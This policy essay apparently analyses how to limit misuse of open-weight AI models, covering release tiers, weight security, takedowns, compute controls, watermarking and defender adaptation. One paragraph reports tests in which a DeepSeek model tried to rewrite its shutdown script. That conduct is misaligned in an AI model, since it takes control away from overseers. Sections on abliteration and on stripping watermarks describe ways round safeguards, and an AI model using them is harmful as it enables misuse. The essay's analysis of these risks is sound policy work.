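DeepSeek grades each area separately and ignores a model's overall ranking (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*). A model that is mediocre in general could still be the best available at biology, and an average would hide this. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can suspend the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability (凤凰网科技, 2026, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*).

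Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters that surround its hosted service. In a recent Concordia AI evaluation, described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. Testing only the hosted version would therefore have underestimated the problem by a factor of more than three. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models, so the difference may also grow.

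Because L3 is defined relative to the frontier, a model can leave it without changing. As competitors improve their hosted models, a model that DeepSeek holds back today will probably fall to L2 within months. Open weights therefore trail hosted models for a while, which lets the world see what people do with a given level of capability while providers can still withdraw it. This is close to the policy that follows from the theory of quasi-option value, provided that somebody monitors the hosted models and shares what they learn.

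The comparison with open models is more worrying, because once somebody publishes a model more dangerous than any before it, every slightly weaker model becomes L1 and needs only ordinary evaluation before release. This is defensible as a judgement about marginal risk, but it also lets small risks add up. 程 reports that DeepSeek records each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which could limit this buildup if the company is willing to refuse a release on those grounds.

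Much depends on DeepSeek's own judgement. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on experts instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analyses of safety margins. It separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the ethics committee must approve the publication of any model at L2 or above. The committee can invite outside experts when it sees a need. But its members come from the company's management, product and operations teams as well as from safety, legal, policy and model development, so the people deciding whether to withhold a model's weights will include some who would rather release them.

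The policy's standing became unclear almost at once. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that by 4 December the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, although users had saved copies and continued to share them. It adds that two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, have also responded to the risks of publishing weights, announcing measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

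### Keeping unreleased weights from thieves

A developer's decision to hold a model back lasts only until somebody steals it. RAND, a US research organisation, proposed a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level describes the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with limited effort |
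| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same organisations when the theft is a top priority |

The steps between levels are large. A company can reach SL2 mostly by doing ordinary security well. RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach in 2024 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

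Much of RAND's advice aims to reduce opportunities for theft. RAND recommends that developers keep copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people who can reach them, look for insider threats and hire outsiders to attempt a break-in. It also recommends hardening the systems through which people use the model, to prevent them from being used to extract the weights.

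A model's large file size can help protect it from theft while it is still private, though it does little to slow copying once the model is public. If the machines holding a 476-gigabyte model could send out only 1 megabit per second in total, a thief would need 44 days to copy it over the network, and staff would have a fair chance of noticing. The same connection could still carry roughly 30,000 word fragments of answers every second. This limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a copy on a drive, which is why RAND also wants controls on people and equipment.

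Anthropic adopted limits on outgoing data as part of stronger protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Greenblatt writes that the company could not rule out that this model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. It designed the new protections to stop most criminal groups but did not claim that they would stop a state determined to steal its weights. This is roughly SL3, which seems to be a level below what a model of interest to foreign governments would need.

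The leading US developers evidently think they have more to do. 程 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced slowdowns to strengthen the security of their weights and their work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. According to 刘, OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow more time for safeguards. DeepSeek has pledged to protect its parameters against theft and unauthorised release. Outsiders can't easily place any of these companies on RAND's scale, because publishing detailed descriptions of their defences would help attackers. An independent inspector could test the defences and publish only each company's level on the scale.

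How much security a model needs depends on whether and when the developer plans to publish it. Stealing an L1 model due for publication next month gives the thief access a month early, while stealing an L3 model that the developer has decided never to publish defeats that decision entirely. Companies that store or run the model need comparable security because intruders can look for the least secure holder, as customers of Fireworks AI discovered.

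Someone may also steal a model before the developer has made any decision about it. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and the later ones may be nearly as capable as the finished version. If someone steals one of these copies, the developer loses control of the model before anyone has tested it or assigned it to a tier. The developer therefore has to choose a level of security when training begins, based on how capable it expects the model to become.

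## Limiting hosting, computing power and use after release

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can do little alone, but many users still depend on other companies to host the weights, rent out chips, or run the model for them. Those companies can refuse, and governments can make some of them refuse. Copies on private disks will remain, so these measures can only make the model harder to find and more expensive to use.

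### What Hugging Face takes down

In 2024, Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request. When they removed that part, the model refused much less often. Others now routinely do this to new models and call it abliteration. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards.

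That number is a poor measure of danger because many of these models may be small or near-copies of one another. But some are capable. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3, Z.AI's open-weight model, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed. Versions without those restrictions were still on Hugging Face in November.

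Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. People may strip a model's refusals for other reasons, such as getting answers to harmless questions that an over-cautious model refuses. In early October the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same uploader, Audnai, still offers an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 and another abliterated GLM-5.3, which people can download after accepting some conditions. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left others.

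If the decision depended on the model's name, an uploader can evade the rule by giving the same weights a blander name. But names don't fully explain which models stayed up. Another GLM-5.3 derivative remained available although its page says it was built for offensive cybersecurity and its creators claim to have tested it by generating ransomware and keyloggers, programs that record what a person types.

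A stricter platform could remove every stripped model, whatever its name. This would inconvenience security professionals who use such models to attack their own employers' systems with permission. Its effect would also be limited, because the original GLM-5.3 would still be available and tools for removing refusals are free. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one called Heretic, says that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". The platform would have to remove the original too to keep the stripped model from anyone able to use Heretic, which would also take the original away from every lawful user.

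There is still a case for taking down the stripped versions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes that from distributing the results to everyone. Many people will download a file but never learn to modify one. The platform's record suggests that it has hardly tried to limit access for these people, so the record is weak evidence of how much a serious effort would achieve.

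Such an effort might also drive uploaders elsewhere. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which its developer, Mistral, released through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open models, without other measures, moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. Journalists could count 6,500 stripped models because the uploaders had tagged them on a public website. After a purge, fewer people would find the models, but investigators would also know less about the people who did. If a model posed a serious danger, removing it would probably still be worthwhile.

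### Whether conditions of use survive copying

Some developers publish weights under a licence that forbids harmful uses, but most don't. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive licences, which cannot restrict what people use a model for. Another 17.8% have custom licences with rules on acceptable use.

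In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to such restrictions when people make derivatives. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found about a million links between a model and one made from it. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions, up to ten steps from the original. For example, a fine-tuned version is one step from the original, and a compressed copy of that version is two steps away.

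The share of descendant models that still displayed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps from parent to child. At that rate, only a fifth would display one after three steps. A child model inherits its parent's weights automatically, but the licence carries over only if the child's publisher restates it.

Xu and colleagues also examined how often an outsider could tell from public information whether restrictions applied. One step from the original, an outsider could tell for 38% of models. The share sometimes rose above half over the next three steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The researchers call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share drops below their chosen threshold of 20% there. Where this horizon falls matters less than the finding that outsiders could not tell for most models even at the first step.

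Restrictions seem to persist better in software than in models. On PyPI, a large library of Python packages, they weakened over the first two steps and then roughly levelled off. Packages there list the other packages they rely on in machine-readable form. The comparison is loose because the researchers scored how strict the software licences were, but for models they only checked whether any restriction was visible.

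They then simulated three rules that a platform could adopt. Two fill in a model's missing licence from its ancestors. These did not move the horizon until the platform had enforced them on at least half of the models with missing information, because many models have no ancestor with a usable licence. The third also requires a definite licence for models without such an ancestor and treats them as restricted by default. At 75% enforcement, it moved the average horizon to nearly 20 steps. It would also restrict some models that nobody had meant to restrict, which would make it harder for people to build on them.

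None of this would deter a criminal, who can ignore a prohibition. Xu and colleagues note that they measured whether terms are visible, not whether they are legally binding, so an obligation may continue after its label is gone. Visible terms mostly help companies that want to comply. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises rights holders who need compliance to also use contracts or controlled access.

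The family records may be more useful than the licences. If a platform had to withdraw a dangerous model, it could use the declared links to find thousands of derivatives within hours, though it would miss those whose makers had hidden their origin.

### Who can refuse to run the model

The largest open-weight models are too big for an ordinary computer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. One data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory could run gpt-oss-120b, but Kimi K3 would need 20 such chips just to hold its weights, and more for its working memory. At about $4 per chip per hour, roughly the rate for Maiwald and colleagues' computing, 20 chips would cost about $1,920 a day.

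A successful ransomware group can afford that, but it still has to get the chips from somewhere. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

Companies that run models for paying customers can remove much of that obstacle. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes a startup called Abliteration that sells access to a stripped version of GLM-5.3. It launched the service at the end of August 2026, the same month Z.AI released the original weights. Customers can use it for offensive hacking work that mainstream models refuse, without owning special hardware.

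A service like this is also easier to control than a file. Abliteration can see what its customers ask for, and its model will not write sexual material about children or text about self-harm. The company could also refuse other requests or check who its customers are, but the US government does not require it to. The voluntary framework for pre-release safety checks that the Trump administration introduced in August does not cover open models, and no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards.

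Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse. This seems right for firms that run the model themselves. They could refuse to offer a model after a credible warning, or offer it only to customers they have checked. Companies that only rent out machines can see who is paying and how many chips the customer uses, but normally not which model is running. Inspecting the machines would expose the confidential work of customers such as hospitals and banks. A more tolerable rule would require identification from anyone who rents, say, 16 or more chips at once.

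The US government has begun to require checks of this kind for a different purpose. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), overseas data centres face new licence requirements for US chips if they remotely supply significant computing power to companies based in certain countries. These are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

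Its main aim is to stop those companies from training advanced models, so it will do little to stop a criminal from renting 20 chips to run an existing model. It also burdens lawful users. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a US company and the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian university may therefore wait for chips that the local office of a US firm can get without a licence.

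Customers can evade these checks by ordering through a front company, splitting an order among several providers or using a stolen account. Each method takes some effort and leaves records that investigators might use later.

Compression weakens the hardware barrier more permanently. At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The published file uses about 4.5 bits per parameter, so it fits on 20. At 2 bits it would fit on nine, although it would probably make more mistakes. Someone with the weights can also distil the model into a smaller one, and no provider can stop them by closing their account.

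Someone willing to wait can also use less hardware. Suppose a model of this size uses only 50 billion of its parameters for each word fragment, or about 28 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per parameter. A computer that read them from a fast drive at 7 gigabytes per second would need four seconds per fragment, or a little over an hour for an answer of 1,000 fragments. This would be too slow for controlling a live attack on a network, but someone who wanted a single set of instructions could wait. Limits on computing power therefore restrict large-scale use much more than access to any one answer.

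Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns against treating chips as a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their algorithms and a grey market in chips is growing faster than the authorities can respond. It suggests controlling access to running models as well. Providers' refusals would probably matter most in the first year or two after a very large model is released, before cheaper chips and smaller versions make similar abilities available on a single machine.

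### What export controls can reach

Export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad, work poorly on a file that people in every country can already download. The US government accepted this when it wrote a control on model weights in January 2025. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations but excluded any whose weights had been published. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

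In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips and rented computing power are plausible chokepoints because someone has to supply them. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, Sherman (2026) argues that export controls have worked far less well on intangible goods, such as software and data, than on physical ones.

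A hosted model is easier to restrict than a published one, but a restriction can still affect more users than it targets. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

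A single letter from the government made Anthropic withdraw models worldwide. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter might have stopped the company's own service but not anyone else's copy. Because the restriction was so broad, every American customer also lost access, although the order was meant to keep the models from foreigners.

A government could instead require a licence before publication, while control is still possible, but this would end open release in the usual sense. Just Security notes that developers would have to verify their users' identities, and that export controls do little about domestic misuse. In the United States, a licensing rule might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as protected speech, but still recommends building free-speech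 protections into any licensing scheme.

The US government has also considered punishing foreign developers or the companies that use their models. An article in Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over claims of distillation. Organisations on that list have restricted access to American technology.

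Sanctions could discourage further releases, but they cannot recall weights that are already public. A ban on using the models would mostly affect businesses that comply. Even Anthropic, which competes with open models, does not support such bans. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

### What an EU recall could achieve

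Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products that people build from models. Withdrawal means preventing a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a product back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. A provider can do both with a hosted model. Once it has published the weights, it can withdraw its own file but cannot recall copies that others hold, and fining the provider would not make that possible.

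The power could still be useful. A request would probably persuade major platforms to remove their copies, and businesses to look for a replacement, even though Article 93 addresses only the provider. It would also show that the Commission considered the danger serious. These effects would be strongest among law-abiding companies in Europe, some of which would have to rebuild products based on the model. A provider outside Europe with no European business could ignore the request more easily, and anonymous uploaders could ignore it altogether.

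This power would be most useful to the Commission during a staged release, while the provider still hosts the model and only approved partners have the weights. But using it at that stage would mean acting on test results before any serious incident had occurred, which is harder to justify politically than acting after one.

### Tracing copies and outputs

Platforms and investigators could enforce any of these limits better if they could recognise a model under a new name. A fingerprint is a feature that links a derivative to its source. The simplest method compares the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so a derivative remains much more similar to its source than to a separately trained model. An uploader can disguise the file by reordering the model's internal units, but an investigator who expects this can often undo it.

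Investigators cannot compare weights when a suspect offers the model only as a service. The developer can prepare for this by training a few secret question-and-answer pairs into the model before release, as a fingerprint. Suppose there are ten pairs, and an unrelated model would give each answer by chance one time in 1,000. The probability that it would give at least three of the ten answers is about one in eight million. The fingerprint can therefore remain useful after further training has destroyed most of it.

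A planted fingerprint is a trained behaviour, like a refusal, so deliberate retraining can presumably remove it. Its one advantage is that the attacker doesn't know the secret questions. But investigators reveal them whenever they test a hostile service, so each question may work only a few times. Someone could also train a new model on the old one's answers to ordinary questions, and the secret questions and answers might not carry over. Xu and colleagues list signatures in the weights among several promising ways to record a model's origin, but say all of them are at an early technical stage.

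One common way to watermark a model's text is to use a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before choosing each word fragment, and slightly favour one half. In 200 fragments of ordinary text, about 100 should come from the favoured halves. Ordinary text would reach 140 only about once in 130 million tries, so if a passage does, somebody with the key can be almost certain that it came from watermarked software. If a person then rewrites half of the passage, the expected count falls to 120, which is too weak for an accusation because ordinary text would reach it about once in 350 tries. A website that flagged posts at that level would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of every million ordinary posts of the same length.

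Watermarking text works for a hosted model because the provider controls the software that chooses the words. With open weights, the user controls that software and can leave the watermark out. Tse and colleagues add that a user can remove a watermark built into the weights by fine-tuning or editing them. Watermarks may therefore help identify text from careless users of an open model, but a missing watermark is not evidence that a person wrote the text.

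Neither method identifies the person using the model. If investigators find that an attack used a copy of Kimi K3, thousands of people could still have launched it. Fingerprints are more useful when few people hold the weights. A developer that shares a private model with 500 researchers could mark each copy differently, so that a leaked file would point to one recipient. That might discourage leaks. However, two dishonest recipients could compare their copies to find the marks, and an honest recipient whose computer was hacked would fall under suspicion.

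### Casual users and determined groups

Casual misuse would fall most if platforms took down models whose safeguards have been removed and companies refused to run them. Someone who wants a large model to write ransomware, but can neither remove its safeguards nor set up 20 chips, needs a ready-made file and a service willing to run it. If the major platforms and providers refused, many such people would give up or settle for a weaker model that runs on a laptop. Lawful users would lose relatively little as long as the original model stays available and vetted security testers can get access to a version without safeguards.

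A well-funded criminal group can remove the safeguards itself, keep the weights on its own drives and ignore any licence or recall. Checks on large rentals of computing power would hinder it more. A front company may pass them, but it takes time to set up and can lead the police back to its owners. The checks would matter most for attacks that need thousands of attempts or many copies of the model running at once.

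The group could avoid the checks by buying its own chips. That would cost more upfront and require people who can maintain them, but no provider could then cut off the group's access. An intelligence agency may already have a suitable data centre and could run the model on the day of its release.

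## Protecting what a released model could be used against

Intelligence agencies can also lose dangerous software. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network to run an attacker's code on someone else's computer. The NSA kept the flaw secret for more than five years, until it learned that hackers might have stolen EternalBlue. Nobody could recall any stolen copies, but Microsoft could still fix Windows, so the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw.

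| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft publishes a patch | 0 |
| 14 April | A group called the Shadow Brokers publishes the exploit | 31 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry ransomware begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | The NotPetya malware begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries, according to Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018). Estimates of the damage range from about $4 billion to more than $8 billion. NotPetya, which the US government attributes to the Russian military (CISA, *Petya Ransomware*), cost more. Fortune (2018) reported that the shipping company Maersk alone spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers. The White House put NotPetya's total damage at $10 billion.

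Slow patching accounts for most of the damage WannaCry did. The central technology body of England's National Health Service (NHS) sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had done so. The National Audit Office, which examines UK government spending, found that every infected NHS organisation was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

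Microsoft released a free patch for Windows XP and other retired versions only on 13 May, a day after WannaCry struck. Officials had told health trusts in 2014 that they needed robust plans to stop using such software by April 2015. The remedy was to replace those computers, which takes much longer than installing an update. A properly configured firewall would also have kept WannaCry out, even if the computers behind it were unpatched.

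Missing patches explain less of the damage from NotPetya than from WannaCry. ISACA's *Petya/NotPetya* quotes a researcher who said that the malware also spread inside networks through ordinary Windows administration tools, so it could reach patched machines from an unpatched one. Patching nearly every machine may therefore fail to protect a network, just as deleting nearly every copy of a model fails to recall it. If 990 of a network's 1,000 computers had been patched, those 990 would have been protected against WannaCry, but NotPetya could still have spread to them from the other ten.

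EternalBlue was unusually easy to defend against because it depended on one flaw, and a computer with the patch was permanently safe from it. A capable model can look for new flaws, write different exploits and help with fraud, so no single patch can make it harmless. Defenders have to strengthen many kinds of target, often before they know which one an attacker will choose.

### Where harm can be interrupted

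*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five steps by which a model leads to harm: somebody develops an ability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Safeguards and release decisions act on the first two steps. Once the weights are public, those steps are over, and measures to reduce the damage have to act on the remaining three. The researchers call such measures adaptation and divide them into three kinds. Their example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message for a particular person.

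| Kind of adaptation | What it does | Against spear phishing | Against an exploit like EternalBlue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes harmful use harder or more costly | Keep staff names and contact details private | Find and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Stops the use from causing the initial harm | Train staff, and let few of them open sensitive files | Install patches and configure firewalls |
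| Remedy | Limits what follows from the initial harm | Keep some false documents among the real ones | Restore backups, and send patients to other hospitals |

Punishment counts as avoidance even though it comes after the crime, because its main purpose is to deter people. It does little to deter a foreign intelligence service. Remedies do not prevent the initial harm, but they work whoever the attacker is and however the attack was done, which makes them valuable when nobody can predict what a model will be used for.

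Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to help with brainstorming and do not claim that any particular measure works. They also warn that adaptation can be very slow. Society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, while AI models become more capable every few months.

### How much time defenders have

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time by which widely available models lag behind the best ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

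She proposed the idea as an alternative to indefinitely preventing the spread of dangerous abilities. The first developer to reach a given level of ability pays a great deal, but the cost of matching it then falls fast. A model that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a good gaming laptop in a couple of years. A government trying to keep a given ability from criminals would therefore have to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

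Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models with a new ability, and Toner values the existing lag for this reason. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting an ability before it arrives, so that preparation starts sooner. Toner does not promise that the time will be enough. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer for that improvement.

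In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the buffer for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A data analyst with no security background could probably manage the easiest 18, while the hardest eight called for ten or more years' experience. For each open-weight model, the testers then looked for a closed model, one whose weights are private, with a similar score and counted the months between the two releases.

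Each model also made ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
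| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the network results less, because they come from fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders. The testers also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

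When models improve this fast, a lag of a few months makes a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks roughly 35% to 55% as long as those the leading model can handle. But the same rate means that open models soon gain the abilities that worry people in today's closed models. In April 2026 AISI saw some of its largest jumps yet, in the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag held, open models would match them between August and November. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether this would happen.

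### How long organisations take to patch

Judged by the median alone, organisations seem to patch well within a buffer of 4 to 7 months. Verizon, a US telecommunications company that also sells security services, publishes a yearly study of data breaches. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The buffer is about three to five times as long.

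The 43-day median presumably describes only the flaws that organisations fixed. The same study, which covered about 13,000 organisations, also looked at flaws that the US government lists because attackers are already using them. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these, down from 38% a year earlier. The data ends in October 2025, before attackers' use of AI to find flaws rose sharply, so slow patching is an older problem that capable models have made more dangerous.

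A growing backlog can also make a long buffer useless. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier. Suppose a company used to receive and fix 100 vulnerabilities a month, and now receives 150 but still fixes only 100. After a seven-month buffer it is 350 behind, so more time helps only if it also fixes vulnerabilities faster.

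Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of a program, find what changed and attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. A model speeds this up. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), AI is shortening the time to attack from months to hours. GLM-5.3's exploits for known browser flaws are an example of this kind of work. The buffer gives software makers time to prepare a patch, but their customers can't install it until it is released, which is also when attackers can start studying it.

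A simple model shows how much a head start is worth. Suppose that defenders discover a flaw *L* days before attackers could find it with their own models. The software maker needs *m* days to write a patch, the customer needs *c* more days to install it, and an attacker who learns of the flaw needs *a* days to build an attack. The attacker learns of it after *L* days or when the patch appears, whichever comes first. The customer is then exposed for

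*m* + *c* − *a* − min(*L*, *m*) days,

or not at all if the result is negative.

With *m* = 30, *c* = 43 and *a* = 1, a customer is exposed for 72 days if there is no head start. A 30-day head start reduces this to 42 days, and a longer one does not reduce it further. If the program also updates itself in three days, exposure falls to two days. On these assumptions, automatic updates reduce exposure more than several extra months of warning would. The extra months would still help a software maker with hundreds of flaws to fix, since it cannot write all the patches in the first 30 days.

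### Cyber attack

Most protection against hacking depends on the companies that write software and the organisations that run it. A software maker can use a strong model to find and fix flaws in its own code before release. If it runs the program on its own servers, it can also install later fixes the same day, without waiting for anyone else. Organisations have to do more themselves for software on their own machines. They can turn on automatic updates, close unnecessary connections to the internet and keep backups that an intruder cannot reach.

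Some of this work takes hours, but replacing old equipment takes years, as the health service's struggle with Windows XP suggests, and a hospital can't switch off a scanner in use to test an update. A firewall or a separate network is often the only quick way to protect such machines, and unlike a patch, it also works against flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

Organisations have less control over their suppliers. Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved third parties, after a 60% rise in such breaches. NotPetya spread from the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm to some of the world's largest companies. Many of those victims could have secured their own machines properly and still installed the malware with an update they had reason to trust. Automatic updates therefore protect against slow patching but can also deliver malware from a compromised supplier. Slow patching is a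 much more common problem, so most organisations should still turn them on.

Governments matter most in protecting power grids, hospitals and water systems, where an attack hurts many people besides the owner. Toner suggests a large programme to teach operators what AI-assisted attacks look like and help them rework their security. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest spare capacity, such as backup power for hospitals, and rehearsals for restarting an electricity grid. Operators need the spare capacity because some attacks will succeed. Small organisations with old equipment and no security staff will probably remain the most exposed, and a warning won't help them much unless it comes with money or people to act on it.

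### Biological weapons

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* says that developers, in their own reports, and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, including one with biological weapons, as a credible concern. The length of the buffer is less clear for biology than for hacking. AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other abilities, and nobody seems to have published a comparable lag for biology. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, which would mean that a good part of it has now passed.

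Protection can start with physical materials, because a weapon requires them and a model supplies only knowledge. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call for more rigorous screening. Screening suits the problem well because a company can refuse an order without knowing whether the customer used AI, or which model.

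The evidence on how well screening works is mixed. In an FBI-approved test that MIT researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped pieces of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI design tools could alter dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. Before publishing, the team told the software's makers, who prepared an update. The updated software caught about 97% of the altered designs that seemed most likely to still work, although nobody had made these proteins to test whether they did.

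This was the right order of events, and better than with EternalBlue, because the defenders found the weakness themselves. A handful of software makers could also fix it for many companies within months. But a company that doesn't screen gains nothing from an update to screening software. US rules from 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Legally requiring every seller to screen would close more of the gap than better software, but the requirement would need to cover other countries too, because customers can order from abroad.

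Other measures would help once a dangerous pathogen has already got out. Health agencies can look for unusual outbreaks, and governments can stockpile masks and protective clothing, which work against many diseases. Toner also suggests broad antiviral drugs and a universal flu vaccine, but these are slower. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was extraordinarily quick, but still longer than the lag AISI measured for hacking. A stockpile of masks is therefore more useful in the first months of an outbreak than a vaccine programme that has yet to start.

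During those months almost everyone is exposed, including people in countries that had no part in releasing the model. A hospital can restore its computers from a backup after a cyber attack, but it cannot bring back patients who die in an epidemic. This is a good reason to spend heavily on protection against biological attack even if a cyber attack is much more likely.

### Fraud and fabricated images

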